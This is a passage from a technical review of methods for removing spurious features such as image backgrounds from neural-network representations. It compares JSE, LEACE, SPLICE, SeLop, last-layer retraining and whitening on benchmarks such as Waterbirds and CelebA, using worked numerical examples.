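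$$0.96x_1 + 0.27x_2 \approx 0.96y + 0.53a + \text{noise}$$

The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Removed | Bird matches background | Bird conflicts with background |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 23% |
| Difference of means | 54% | 96% |
| JSE's background direction | 93% | 67% |
| The background feature exactly | 84% | 84% |

JSE performs much better on its worst group than the first two methods, but it doesn't recover the true background feature. Tilting the bird classifier towards the background greatly reduces its loss, but the constraint then forces the background classifier away from its own best direction by the same angle. The total loss is lowest at a tilt of about 15°. JSE therefore leaves some of the background's original influence in place, whereas the difference of means reverses it.

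The simulation in the 2024 paper favours the method more. Of its 20 features, one determines the spurious label and another the task label, each through a logistic curve, and these two features are correlated. Each label depends only on its own feature, so neither classifier improves by using the other's feature. With enough data, even an ordinary logistic regression would find the right spurious direction. INLP would then go wrong in the next round, because the task feature still correlates with the spurious label. This fits the finding that INLP got worse as the sample grew. It also suggests that JSE's second test matters at least as much as its right-angle requirement in this simulation.

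At a correlation of 0.9, worst-group accuracy in the simulation was 80.3% for JSE, 68.4% for standard training, 52.3% for RLACE, 51.0% for LEACE and 47.1% for INLP.

### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

For images, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each dataset and kept the first 300 principal components of its features. They then applied each removal method and refitted the last layer. They varied how often the label and the spurious attribute agreed in the training data, from 50% to 90% of images, and tested on data where the two were uncorrelated. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%), averaged over five runs.

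| Method | Waterbirds, 50% | 70% | 90% | CelebA, 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.3 | 83.6 | 72.4 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 55.3 |
| INLP | 87.4 | 85.2 | 71.8 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 57.4 |
| RLACE | 87.5 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 82.0 | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| LEACE | 87.6 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 82.5 | 72.9 | 59.6 |
| JSE | 87.6 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 74.4 |

With no correlation in the training data, every method performs about the same, so removing the background barely affects performance. At 90% correlation, LEACE and RLACE perform well below standard training on Waterbirds and only slightly above it on CelebA. JSE's performance doesn't drop on Waterbirds as the correlation rises. On CelebA it drops 6.5 points, compared with 26 for standard training.

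The individual groups show what went wrong with erasure. These are the Waterbirds accuracies (%) at 90%:

| Group | Standard training | INLP | RLACE | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.4 | 71.8 | 57.4 | 61.1 | 91.9 |
| Landbird on water | 77.5 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9 | 92.7 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 89.6 |
| Waterbird on water | 92.0 | 79.7 | 75.5 | 78.6 | 88.8 |
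| Average | 86.7 | 82.0 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 90.4 |

(JSE's worst-group figure of 87.8% is lower than any number in its column because the worst group varied from run to run.)

With LEACE, accuracy was lowest on the two groups where bird and background match, which make up 90% of the training images. LEACE raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 95.4%, but lowered it on landbirds on land from 98.4% to 61.1%. The two-feature example predicts this pattern when the background's influence reverses. Holstege and colleagues also saw signs of this reversal in a heatmap of one image after INLP, where the water behind a waterbird contributed to the wrong answer, "landbird".

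This doesn't contradict LEACE's guarantee, which covers predicting the background but not the bird. Still, anyone whose new images resembled the training images would get worse results with LEACE than without it.

The first step of the experiment is also relevant to deleting leading components. Holstege and colleagues kept the 300 leading components, then used JSE to search them for background directions. On Waterbirds, using all 2,048 features instead made little or no difference. The components with the most variance therefore contained enough information about the bird for JSE to do well, just as four components were sufficient in the fine-tuned network.

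JSE's advantage didn't extend to text. In one test, the task was to tell whether two sentences contradicted each other, and the spurious attribute was a pair of exclamation marks at the end. At a 90% correlation, JSE reached 63.4% accuracy on the worst group, and LEACE reached 67.6%. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning the language model made the two properties overlap in its features.

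### When the directions aren't at right angles

A network need not represent two properties at right angles. The angle also depends on the scale of the features. Doubling one feature can change the angle between two directions, even though an unregularised linear classifier can still make the same predictions by halving that feature's weight.

Holstege and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that JSE doesn't need the whole background subspace to be perpendicular to the whole bird subspace. If both subspaces have many dimensions, it may be enough to find perpendicular parts of them that predict the two labels well.

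They also ran their simulation with the true directions 75° apart. JSE found a perpendicular pair close to them, so it removed a little of the task direction and left a little of the spurious one. Its accuracy fell slightly but stayed above that of the others. The other methods lost accuracy even without any correlation, because deleting the spurious direction also deletes the part of the task direction that lies along it.

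An angle of 75° only mildly violates the orthogonality assumption, because deleting one of two such directions removes only about 7% of the squared length of the other. At 45° it would remove half, and the 2024 paper doesn't test a violation that severe. The true directions in real features are unknown, so their angle can't be measured, and the good results on Waterbirds are only indirect evidence that the assumption is close enough there.

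### Comparison with reweighting

JSE requires a background label for each training image. The same labels allow a simpler remedy: keeping all the features and changing how much each image counts. Holstege and colleagues compared JSE with four such methods, applying each to the last layer of the fine-tuned network. Group-balanced sampling draws equally from all groups. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest. Just Train Twice gives more weight to images that a first model misclassified, so it requires group labels only for validation.

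| Method | Waterbirds worst group, 90% | 95% | CelebA worst group, 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | 87.8 | 83.3 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 87.6 | 86.4 | 77.9 | 76.2 |
| Group DRO | 85.9 | 85.1 | 75.8 | 69.4 |
| Subsampling | 78.3 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 74.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.9 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 50.2 |

At a 90% correlation, JSE and group-balanced sampling perform almost equally on Waterbirds, but balanced sampling is 3.5 points better on CelebA. At 95%, the correlation in the standard Waterbirds training set, balanced sampling is better on both datasets. JSE's weakest Waterbirds groups at 95% are the two rare ones, with accuracies of 84.0% and 85.0%, which suggests that the background still has some influence.

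Holstege and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of images at 95% in which bird and background conflict. Only those images can distinguish the two directions. The shortage may not be the only cause, since JSE left some background in the two-feature example even with unlimited data.

JSE has a clearer advantage when background labels are scarce. It can estimate the directions from a small labelled sample, remove them from every image's features, and then train the bird classifier on the whole dataset. The reweighting methods that need group labels can train only on the labelled sample. With 500 labelled images, JSE had higher average worst-group accuracy than balanced sampling on both datasets. With 1,000 or 1,500 labelled images on CelebA, balanced sampling and subsampling did better than JSE, though results varied a lot between runs.

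Holstege and colleagues also value JSE as a way to find out what a network relies on. Reweighting can make a classifier more accurate on rare groups, but it doesn't identify background directions.

### Erasing the background but keeping the covariance

Another way to protect the task is to keep LEACE's guarantee and add a condition. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a method called SPLICE, which looks for the matrix $P$ that changes the features least while satisfying

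$$P\,\text{Cov}(z, a) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\text{Cov}(z, y) = \text{Cov}(z, y)$$

The first condition, the one LEACE imposes, erases the background. The second keeps the covariance between every feature and the bird label unchanged. A solution exists as long as the features' covariance with the background and their covariance with the bird label don't point in the same direction.

For a background with two values, the solution has a simple form. With $\delta$ (the difference of means) and $\mu$ (the overall mean) as in LEACE, and $c = \text{Cov}(z, y)$, it is

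$$r(z) = z - \delta\, q^\top(z - \mu), \qquad q^\top \delta = 1, \qquad q^\top c = 0$$

LEACE and ordinary projection also subtract a multiple of $\delta$ from each image's features. The methods differ only in $q$, which determines how much to subtract. The condition $q^\top c = 0$ means the amount SPLICE subtracts is uncorrelated with the type of bird. SPLICE uses the $q$ that changes the features least among all those that satisfy both conditions.

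This protection can require changing the features much more than LEACE does. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $\delta$ and $c$ after whitening, SPLICE's average squared change to the features is $1/\sin^2\varphi$ times LEACE's. At a right angle, the two methods are identical. A stronger correlation between bird and background tends to make the angle smaller and the change larger.

In the two-feature example with a 95% skew, the angle is about 11°, so SPLICE changes the features about 29 times as much as LEACE. Both methods leave a single number, roughly $0.91y - 0.82a + \text{noise}$, in which the background's influence is reversed. This number's covariance with the bird label is only 0.17. SPLICE restores the first feature's covariance to its original value of 1 by multiplying the number by 5.8, but this also multiplies the noise by 5.8, so restoring the covariance adds no information about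 the bird, which is no easier to recognise than after LEACE.

Holstege and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that the method prioritizes preserving covariance over keeping changes to the features small, and can distort them. They also report that it sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

### Why refitting can cancel the difference

The 2025 paper proves that the added condition often makes no difference. Suppose two projections, $P_A$ and $P_B$, delete the same directions but produce different outputs.

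1. If two images have the same features after $P_A$, they differ only along the deleted directions. They therefore also have the same features after $P_B$.
2. The same is true in reverse, so an invertible linear map $F$ converts one set of outputs into the other: $P_B z = F P_A z$.
3. Any classifier with weights $\theta$ on the first set has an exact counterpart on the second, with weights $F^{-\top}\theta$, because $(F P_A z)^\top F^{-\top}\theta = (P_A z)^\top \theta$.
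4. The two sets of features therefore allow exactly the same predictions. If the training loss has a single best solution and no penalty on the weights, refitting arrives at the same predictions either way.

LEACE, SPLICE and ordinary projection of the difference of means all delete the direction $\delta$, so an unregularised classifier fitted afterwards is the same for all three. JSE deletes other directions, which is why it could do much better than LEACE on Waterbirds, whereas SPLICE could not under these conditions.

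The choice of projection matters if the classifier has a penalty on large weights, because the map $F$ changes the size of the weights and equivalent classifiers then receive different penalties. It also matters if nobody refits the last layer, as in the earlier comparison of LEACE with ordinary projection.

The proof also doesn't apply when a linear classifier can separate the training images perfectly, because unregularised logistic regression then has no best solution. Training instead approaches the max-margin classifier, which depends on how the features are scaled. This may well happen with a fine-tuned network that classifies all its training images correctly.

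Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE mainly on text. In one test, they removed gender from the features of biographies, then refitted a classifier to recognise professors. In another, they removed language from the features of comments in three languages, then refitted a classifier to recognise toxic ones. Both classifiers were refitted with a penalty on the weights. As the correlation between the task and the removed attribute rose, SPLICE did better than LEACE and ordinary projection, both on average and on the worst group.

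They also applied it to Llama language models without refitting the last layer. They wanted a model to stop choosing "he" or "she" based on stereotypes about an occupation, but to keep relying on words such as "waitress" that do indicate gender. Each occupation had one score for its stereotype and another for its factual gender. In the original models, one extra point of stereotype multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by between 3.6 and 4.0. All three removals reduced this to between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 would mean no effect. One extra point of factual gender had the following effects.

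| Removal | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary projection | 5.9 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| LEACE | 12.1 | 16.3 | 7.7 |
| SPLICE | 24.3 | 33.2 | 13.4 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual signal than the other methods. It preserved covariance exactly, but the models' behaviour still changed. The effect of the factual signal grew by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and shrank by almost a third in Llama 3.

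The paper's only demonstration on images uses the pixels of CelebA photographs. Holstege and colleagues used SPLICE to remove smiling while preserving glasses, in a sample where the two labels matched in 90% of photographs. SPLICE tended to lighten the area around the eyes of people without glasses and darken it for people with them. This strengthened the visible signs of glasses, much as SPLICE amplified the remaining number in the two-feature example. How SPLICE would affect worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a regularised classifier is an open question.

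### Learning the removed directions from the task alone

JSE and SPLICE both need labels for the spurious attribute. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection*, claim that task labels are enough. Their task is to tell real faces from manipulated ones, and the suspected shortcuts include the person's identity and the background.

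Wang and colleagues start from the same observation as people who delete leading components. In CLIP's patch features for five collections of real and fake faces, 32 of the 1,024 principal components held more than 75% of the variance. They believe that these components mostly represent ordinary image content and that traces of forgery are in the many small ones.

But their method, SeLop, doesn't delete the leading components. It learns which directions to delete:

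1. For each of the last 12 layers of CLIP's image network, create a trainable matrix with 32 columns, and convert it to a matrix $Q$ whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles.
2. Replace the patch features $X$ with $X(I - QQ^\top)$ before passing them to the next layer. Leave the summary vector that the classifier reads unchanged.
3. Train the $Q$ matrices and the final classifier to predict "real" or "fake", with the rest of CLIP frozen.

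This procedure does not constrain $Q$ to the directions of highest variance. Wang and colleagues argue that training will separate shortcuts from causes. If $Q$ captures real traces of forgery, deleting them raises the loss, so training moves $Q$ away from them, whereas deleting a shortcut improves performance on new data.

The trouble is that training never measures performance on new data. A shortcut predicts the label in the training set, so deleting it raises the training loss too. For a linear classifier on frozen features, we can say exactly what the loss prefers. Let $w$ be the best weights on all the features, and choose $Q$ at right angles to $w$. Then

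$$w^\top(I - QQ^\top)z = w^\top z$$

and the loss is the same as before. No other $Q$ can do better, because every classifier on the projected features is also available on the originals. The loss is therefore lowest when $Q$ deletes directions that the classifier ignores, and any shortcut it uses survives, as the background would in the two-feature example.

This argument doesn't apply exactly to SeLop, which deletes directions inside a network. Removing a direction from one layer changes what the later layers compute, and that can lower the training loss. But any change that helps fit the training labels lowers the loss, whether it brings out traces of forgery or a shortcut.

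Wang and colleagues offer an experiment as evidence that they removed the right directions. They trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated videos, and tested on other collections. After training, they passed only the removed part, $XQQ^\top$, through the network and retrained the final classifier. The table gives the AUC for telling fake faces from real ones, where 0.5 is chance.

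| Features passed on | Celeb-DF v1 | Celeb-DF v2 | DFDC | DFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of CLIP's | 0.781 | 0.763 | 0.742 | 0.828 |
| Only the removed part | 0.543 | 0.544 | 0.661 | 0.619 |
| Everything except the removed part | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.853 | 0.926 |

The removed part predicts forgery poorly on new collections, so SeLop probably didn't discard much that was useful. This doesn't show that the removed part contained shortcuts, because irrelevant directions should also fail on new collections. Only shortcuts should work on the training collection, which the experiment didn't test. Frozen layers may also work badly with any 32-dimensional input in place of the original 1,024 dimensions. Testing on held-out videos from FaceForensics++ and repeating the experiment with random subspaces of the same size would help to separate these explanations.

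SeLop's large gains over plain CLIP may come from adapting the network to the task. Its $Q$ matrices contain about 390,000 trainable numbers, while in plain CLIP only a new final classifier was trained. Methods that adapt CLIP in other ways came close to SeLop's AUC of 0.902, averaged over five collections, with 0.896 for Forensics Adapter and 0.886 for Effort.

The number of directions to remove must also be chosen. With 12 layers, removing 36 directions per layer instead of 28 raised the AUC on DFD from 0.918 to 0.932 but lowered it on DFDC from 0.868 to 0.838. Removing 36 directions from each of 16 layers reduced the DFDC AUC to 0.713, worse than plain CLIP. Wang and colleagues chose 32 directions and 12 layers by comparing results on datasets they also used in their main tests, so the reported scores are probably slightly too high.

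## Keeping all the components and changing the classifier

All the methods so far remove something from the features. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary because the problem is how the last layer weights the features. Their skewed networks had still learned to recognise the birds, so a better last layer may be enough.

### Retraining the last layer on balanced groups

Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

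1. Train the network on the skewed training set in the usual way.
2. From images the network did not train on, draw the same number from each group.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new logistic regression to the features of the drawn images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

For Waterbirds, the images came from the validation set. Its smallest groups have 133 images each, so each draw has 532, far fewer than the 2,048 features. To limit overfitting, Kirichenko and colleagues penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. So DFR does drop some features, but these are individual neurons that don't help with the task, whatever their variance.

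In the earlier two-feature example, the background carries no information about the bird once the data is balanced, so the best linear classifier gives the background feature a weight of zero. It scores 84% in every group, the same as after deleting the background feature exactly. More generally, with enough balanced data and no penalty, refitting on all the features can't give a higher average loss than refitting after a deletion, because any classifier on the projected features can also be built from the full set. Deletion could still help when balanced images are scarce, because it leaves fewer directions to overfit.

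The original 2022 results also cover two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another, and the spurious attribute is the presence of words such as "no" and "never". In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the spurious attributes are mentions of groups such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard training (%) | Worst group, DFR (%) | Average, standard training (%) | Average, DFR (%) |
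|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Group DRO, which trains the whole network using group labels for every training image, reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 88.9% on the worst CelebA group. DFR did about as well with group labels for only the validation images. DFR lowered average accuracy by about four points on both image datasets, because the spurious attribute helps on images that resemble the training set. Some of its gain on Waterbirds may come from the extra images, since the validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and the training set has only 56.

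The features aren't always adequate. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, and trained a network to recognise the vehicle. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training image, the network scored 0% on its worst group. A new last layer did about as well as one fitted to the features of a network trained only on digits, which reached 61.4%. When the digit matched the vehicle in 99% or 95% of the training images, a new last layer came close to the best possible accuracy. The network therefore seems to need at least a few exceptions to learn a difficult task feature.

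### Where the gain comes from

Later researchers found that retraining the last layer sometimes helped even when the new images were as skewed as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. On Waterbirds, they trained a network on 80% of the data and refitted its last layer on the other 20%, then compared it with a network trained on all the data. They varied the ratio of rare-group to common-group images from 0.05 to 1, separately for each stage, with the amount of data fixed.

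Refitting clearly helped only when the images used to refit the last layer were better balanced than those used to train the network. Refitting made no clear difference or lowered worst-group accuracy when the datasets kept their natural skew and no balancing was applied. Hill and colleagues got matching results on Waterbirds and CelebA with a Swin Transformer, a newer design than ResNet-50. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

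This also explains some methods that seem to work without group labels. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) gives each image a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability the original network gave to the correct label. With $\gamma = 4$, an image with $p = 0.1$ counts 30 times as much as one of the same class with $p = 0.95$. The network does badly on rare groups, so the weighting brings the groups closer to balance. An earlier success with class-balanced retraining on Waterbirds used images from the validation set, where the groups are better balanced than in the training set. Hill and colleagues conclude that variants without group labels probably can't do better than DFR, which balances the groups exactly.

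### Whitening and deletion as filters

Whitening also keeps every component, but rescales them before the classifier is trained. It subtracts the mean from the features, computes each image's coordinate along each principal component, and divides that coordinate by the component's standard deviation, so that every component has a variance of 1.

Deletion and whitening both multiply each component by a number, $f_k$:

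$$\text{deletion: } f_k = \begin{cases} 0 & k \le K \\ 1 & k > K \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{whitening: } f_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_k}}$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the variance of component $k$ and $K$ is the number of leading components deleted. Let $v_k$ be the change in the classifier's score when the original component changes by one standard deviation. After filtering, a penalty on squared weights charges

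$$\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k f_k^2}$$

for using that component. With no filter, this is the $v_k^2/\lambda_k$ that makes high-variance components cheap to use. The next table gives the charge for $v_k = 1$ in an invented case with five components.

| Variance | Deletion multiplies by | Whitening multiplies by | Charge, no filter | Charge, first two deleted | Charge, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
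| 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Unavailable | 1 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | Unavailable | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Deleting the first two components leaves the classifier's preference for leading components in place, so it now favors the third. If the third also carries background, the problem returns. Whitening removes this preference and keeps every component, so there is no cut-off to choose, and the classifier can still use a leading component that contains information about the bird.

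Whitening is risky because it can amplify noise. In the last row, it multiplies a component with almost no variance by 10, even if that component contains only noise. When there are about as many features as images, the smallest estimated variances are close to zero, so their multipliers become very large. Holstege and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on whitening, therefore use a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts each estimated variance before computing the multipliers.

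Because whitening is reversible, it doesn't change the predictions of an unpenalised classifier with a single best solution. In the two-feature example, the least-squares fit still scores 98% on matching images and 23% on conflicting ones after whitening. The bird feature in that example is noisy, so the background improves predictions on the skewed data whatever its scale.

The theory in the 2026 paper has the same limitation. It covers the simulation described earlier, when there are more noise coordinates than images. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance of the class signal and of the spurious signal before scaling, $\gamma$ the scale of the spurious feature, $\rho$ the correlation between class and spurious attribute, and $\zeta = 1 + \sigma^2$. As the data grow, the max-margin classifier's weights after whitening, converted back to the original features, approach

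$$w_{\text{class}} = \frac{\zeta - \rho^2}{\zeta^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad w_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\gamma\,(\zeta^2 - \rho^2)}$$

The spurious signal's effect on the score is the second weight times $\gamma$, and it no longer depends on the signal's scale. With the simulation's settings ($\sigma = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.8$), the class has an effect of 0.97 and the spurious attribute has an effect of 0.02. If the noise were as large as the signals ($\sigma = 1$), the effects would be 0.40 and 0.24. Whitening should therefore help most when the task feature is clear but has low variance.

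### Whitening before a linear probe

To test whitening on real data, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned separate ResNet-50s on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They used ten random seeds for each image dataset and five for BERT. For each network, they fitted a logistic regression to the features with a penalty on squared weights, weighting the two classes equally on the image datasets. They chose the penalty strength by class-balanced validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. Their Waterbirds validation set was also skewed, with only 13 waterbirds on land among 1,199 images, so tuning on it gave less indirect help in avoiding the spurious correlation than tuning on the usual balanced set.

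On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points compared with no preprocessing. It also significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On both image datasets, it significantly improved equal-group accuracy, which is the average of the groups' accuracies. On MultiNLI, the difference was not statistically significant. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that the task may need negation.

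They also tried standardisation, which scales each neuron to unit variance but leaves the neurons correlated. If ten neurons respond identically to water, standardising them still leaves a component with a variance of 10. On Waterbirds, standardisation did 23.6 points worse than whitening and about ten points worse than doing nothing.

That result complicates the explanation of why whitening works. Holstege and colleagues found that whitening moved the classifier towards low-variance directions, and standardisation did so less. If this move were all that mattered, standardisation should have helped a little. The particular low-variance directions the classifier moves towards must therefore matter too.

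The max-margin argument may also apply less to last layers trained by ordinary gradient descent. Hill and colleagues found that such layers had not reached the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. The penalised probes in the whitening study avoid this problem because the penalty itself favours high-variance components.

The results were similar for two newer networks, a vision transformer pretrained with DINO and the language model DeBERTa, although standardisation did about as well as whitening on CelebA. These tests used only three seeds.

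Holstege and colleagues then added whitening to DFR, AFR and NeuronTune, which deletes neurons that tend to have larger values on misclassified images.

| Method | Effect of whitening on worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| DFR | Better on Waterbirds, no significant change on CelebA or MultiNLI |
| AFR | Better on Waterbirds, no significant change on CelebA or MultiNLI |
| NeuronTune | On Waterbirds, better than standardisation only; 0.8 points worse on MultiNLI |

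Equal-group accuracy also rose for DFR and AFR on Waterbirds but fell by 0.8 points for AFR on CelebA. Holstege and colleagues think whitening adds little elsewhere because these methods already reduce reliance on high-variance components. The small Waterbirds validation set may be another reason for the gain with DFR. Its smallest group has 13 images, so a balanced draw has only about 52. Many different classifiers would fit so few images, so the one chosen depends largely on the penalty.

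### When projection still has an advantage

One argument for projection is that DFR needs images with group labels, including enough from the rare groups. This matters most when nobody has identified the spurious attribute, as with an unnoticed hospital token in X-rays. Inspecting the components might reveal the attribute, and whitening might reduce its influence even if nobody knows about it. The argument doesn't apply to projection methods such as LEACE, which also need attribute labels. Projection can still be the better choice when labels are few, since JSE did better than balanced sampling with 500 labelled images.

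Some methods get balanced data without labelling groups. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on images that combined objects with random backgrounds, which made it more accurate on new combinations of this kind. *SAGE* instead clusters the training images by their features, fine-tunes an image generator on the clusters, and refits the last layer on generated images spread evenly over merged clusters. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, about three points below DFR on each. *SAGE* also trains the network itself on generated images, so these results are not due to refitting alone.

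Another objection to changing only the classifier is that the attribute stays in the features. Anyone who could predict a person's sex from a face network's features before DFR can still do so afterwards, and whitening doesn't prevent it either. This is a serious problem if an organisation shares the features or stores them for later use. If it releases only the predicted hair colour, it matters only whether that prediction depends on sex. Linear erasure also gives only partial protection, since small neural networks recovered most erased attributes in experiments by He and colleagues.

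Retraining also has to start again for each new task, whereas one projection can serve many. It takes little computing, since Kirichenko and colleagues could refit a last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single graphics processor once they had the features. The need for balanced data for each task is a greater burden, so a reusable projection matters most to someone who supplies the same features to many users and wants none of them to rely on a particular attribute.

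A shared projection is appropriate only if the attribute is unwanted in every task. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the network had to recognise the background and the bird was the spurious attribute. With the 95% skew, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on the usual images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. The same group-labelled images could be used to refit the last layer for either task, but features with the background removed would be useless for recognising the background.

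## What is lost as more components are removed

Removing a direction can also remove information about the task. The first few removals may raise worst-group accuracy a lot while barely lowering average accuracy, but later ones may lower both. An invented example with five directions illustrates this trade-off numerically.

### A sweep over five directions

As in the two-feature example, $y = \pm 1$ stands for the bird and $a = \pm 1$ for the background, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 in the training images. An image's feature along direction $i$ is

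$$x_i = t_i\,y + s_i\,a + \text{noise}$$

where $t_i$ is the strength of the task signal, $s_i$ is the strength of the spurious signal, and the noise has variance 1 and is independent for each direction. The classifier gives each direction the weight $w_i = t_i + 0.9\,s_i$. This is the average of $x_i y$ over the training data, so a direction gets a large weight if it goes with the label, whether the bird or the background is responsible.

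The weighted features add up to $Ty + Sa$ plus noise with standard deviation $N$, where

$$T = \sum_i w_i t_i, \qquad S = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad N = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

and the sums run over the directions that remain. The classifier recognises a waterbird when this total is positive. The total averages $T+S$ for waterbirds on water and $T-S$ for waterbirds on land. If $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$, the group accuracies are therefore

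$$\text{matching: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{T+S}{N}\right), \qquad \text{conflicting: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{T-S}{N}\right)$$

Landbirds give the same two numbers by symmetry. The next table lists the five directions and what each adds to $T+S$ and $T-S$.

| Direction | Task strength | Spurious strength | Weight | Added to $T+S$ | Added to $T-S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.45 | 2.32 | −2.03 |
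| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 1.34 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Deleting them from the top gives these results. The last column is for data with the same 95% skew as the training set.

| Directions removed | $T$ | $S$ | $N$ | Matching | Conflicting (worst group) | Average at 95% skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
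| 0 | 2.27 | 3.27 | 2.28 | 99% | 33% | 96% |
| 1 | 2.12 | 1.09 | 1.76 | 97% | 72% | 95% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.20 | 1.36 | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.94 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Removing the first component raises worst-group accuracy by 39 points and lowers average accuracy by less than one point. Removing the second raises worst-group accuracy by another 14 points and lowers average accuracy by about four. Worst-group accuracy peaks after these two removals because only the first two components push images whose background conflicts with their class towards the wrong answer. The third component still contains some background signal, but its task signal is four times as strong, so it helps classify even waterbirds on land. Removing it closes the accuracy gap between groups completely, but leaves every group less accurate than the worst group was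 before.

The peak doesn't depend on the simple weights. If we instead refit the classifier by least squares on the skewed data after each removal, worst-group accuracy is about 48%, 74%, 86%, 83% and 69%. But no cut-off does as well as the best classifier on all five directions. Its weights would cancel the background exactly and still use the bird signal in directions 1 and 2, scoring 89% in every group.

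These directions are constructed, not principal components of real data. They run from highest variance to lowest, but they are correlated because they all share the same bird and background signals. True principal components are uncorrelated, and removing one can reverse the background's influence, as in the two-feature example. A sweep on real features may therefore have several peaks or none.

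### Why some loss is hard to avoid

If bird and background are correlated in a dataset, features that contain no information about the background can't identify the bird perfectly in that data. For example, suppose the two agree in 95% of images. If the features identify the bird without error, the background can be predicted from them with 95% accuracy by guessing the one that usually goes with that bird.

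In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) make this argument for face recognition, where it applies more strictly. A person's recorded gender is the same in every photograph, so features that identify someone also reveal their gender to anyone who has a labelled photograph of them. They conclude that removing gender from the features must make face matching less accurate. In Waterbirds, the link between bird and background is weaker, and a classifier can do well without a perfect representation. The argument therefore rules out only removing all information about the background while keeping all information about the bird.

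Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, list two familiar reasons why removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy. The task features may be noisy, so that even the best classifier benefits from the spurious one, or the removal may damage the task features. Both occur in the five-direction sweep. Khani and Liang also prove that removal can lower accuracy without either cause.

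### Khani and Liang's theorem

The setting is linear regression without noise. Each example has $d$ core features $z$, which determine both the target, $y = \theta^\top z$, and the spurious feature, $s = \beta^\top z$. The spurious feature therefore adds no information, and removing it leaves $z$ intact. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and training selects the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

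One of their examples has three core features, with $\theta = (2, 2, 2)$ and $\beta = (1, 2, -2)$. The only training example is $z = (1, 0, 0)$, with $s = 1$ and $y = 2$.

1. Without $s$, the smallest weights that fit are $(2, 0, 0)$. The model has seen nothing of the second and third features and ignores them.
2. With $s$, it is cheaper to split the work. The model gives weight 1 to the first feature and weight 1 to $s$.
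3. Since $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, this second model is equivalent to the weights $(2, 2, -2)$ on the core features.

The model with $s$ gets the second weight exactly right but the third badly wrong. If the second and third features are uncorrelated in a test group, with mean squares $v_2$ and $v_3$, the squared error is $16v_3$ with $s$ and $4v_2 + 4v_3$ without it. Removing $s$ increases the error in groups where $v_2$ is more than three times $v_3$ and reduces it where $v_2$ is less.

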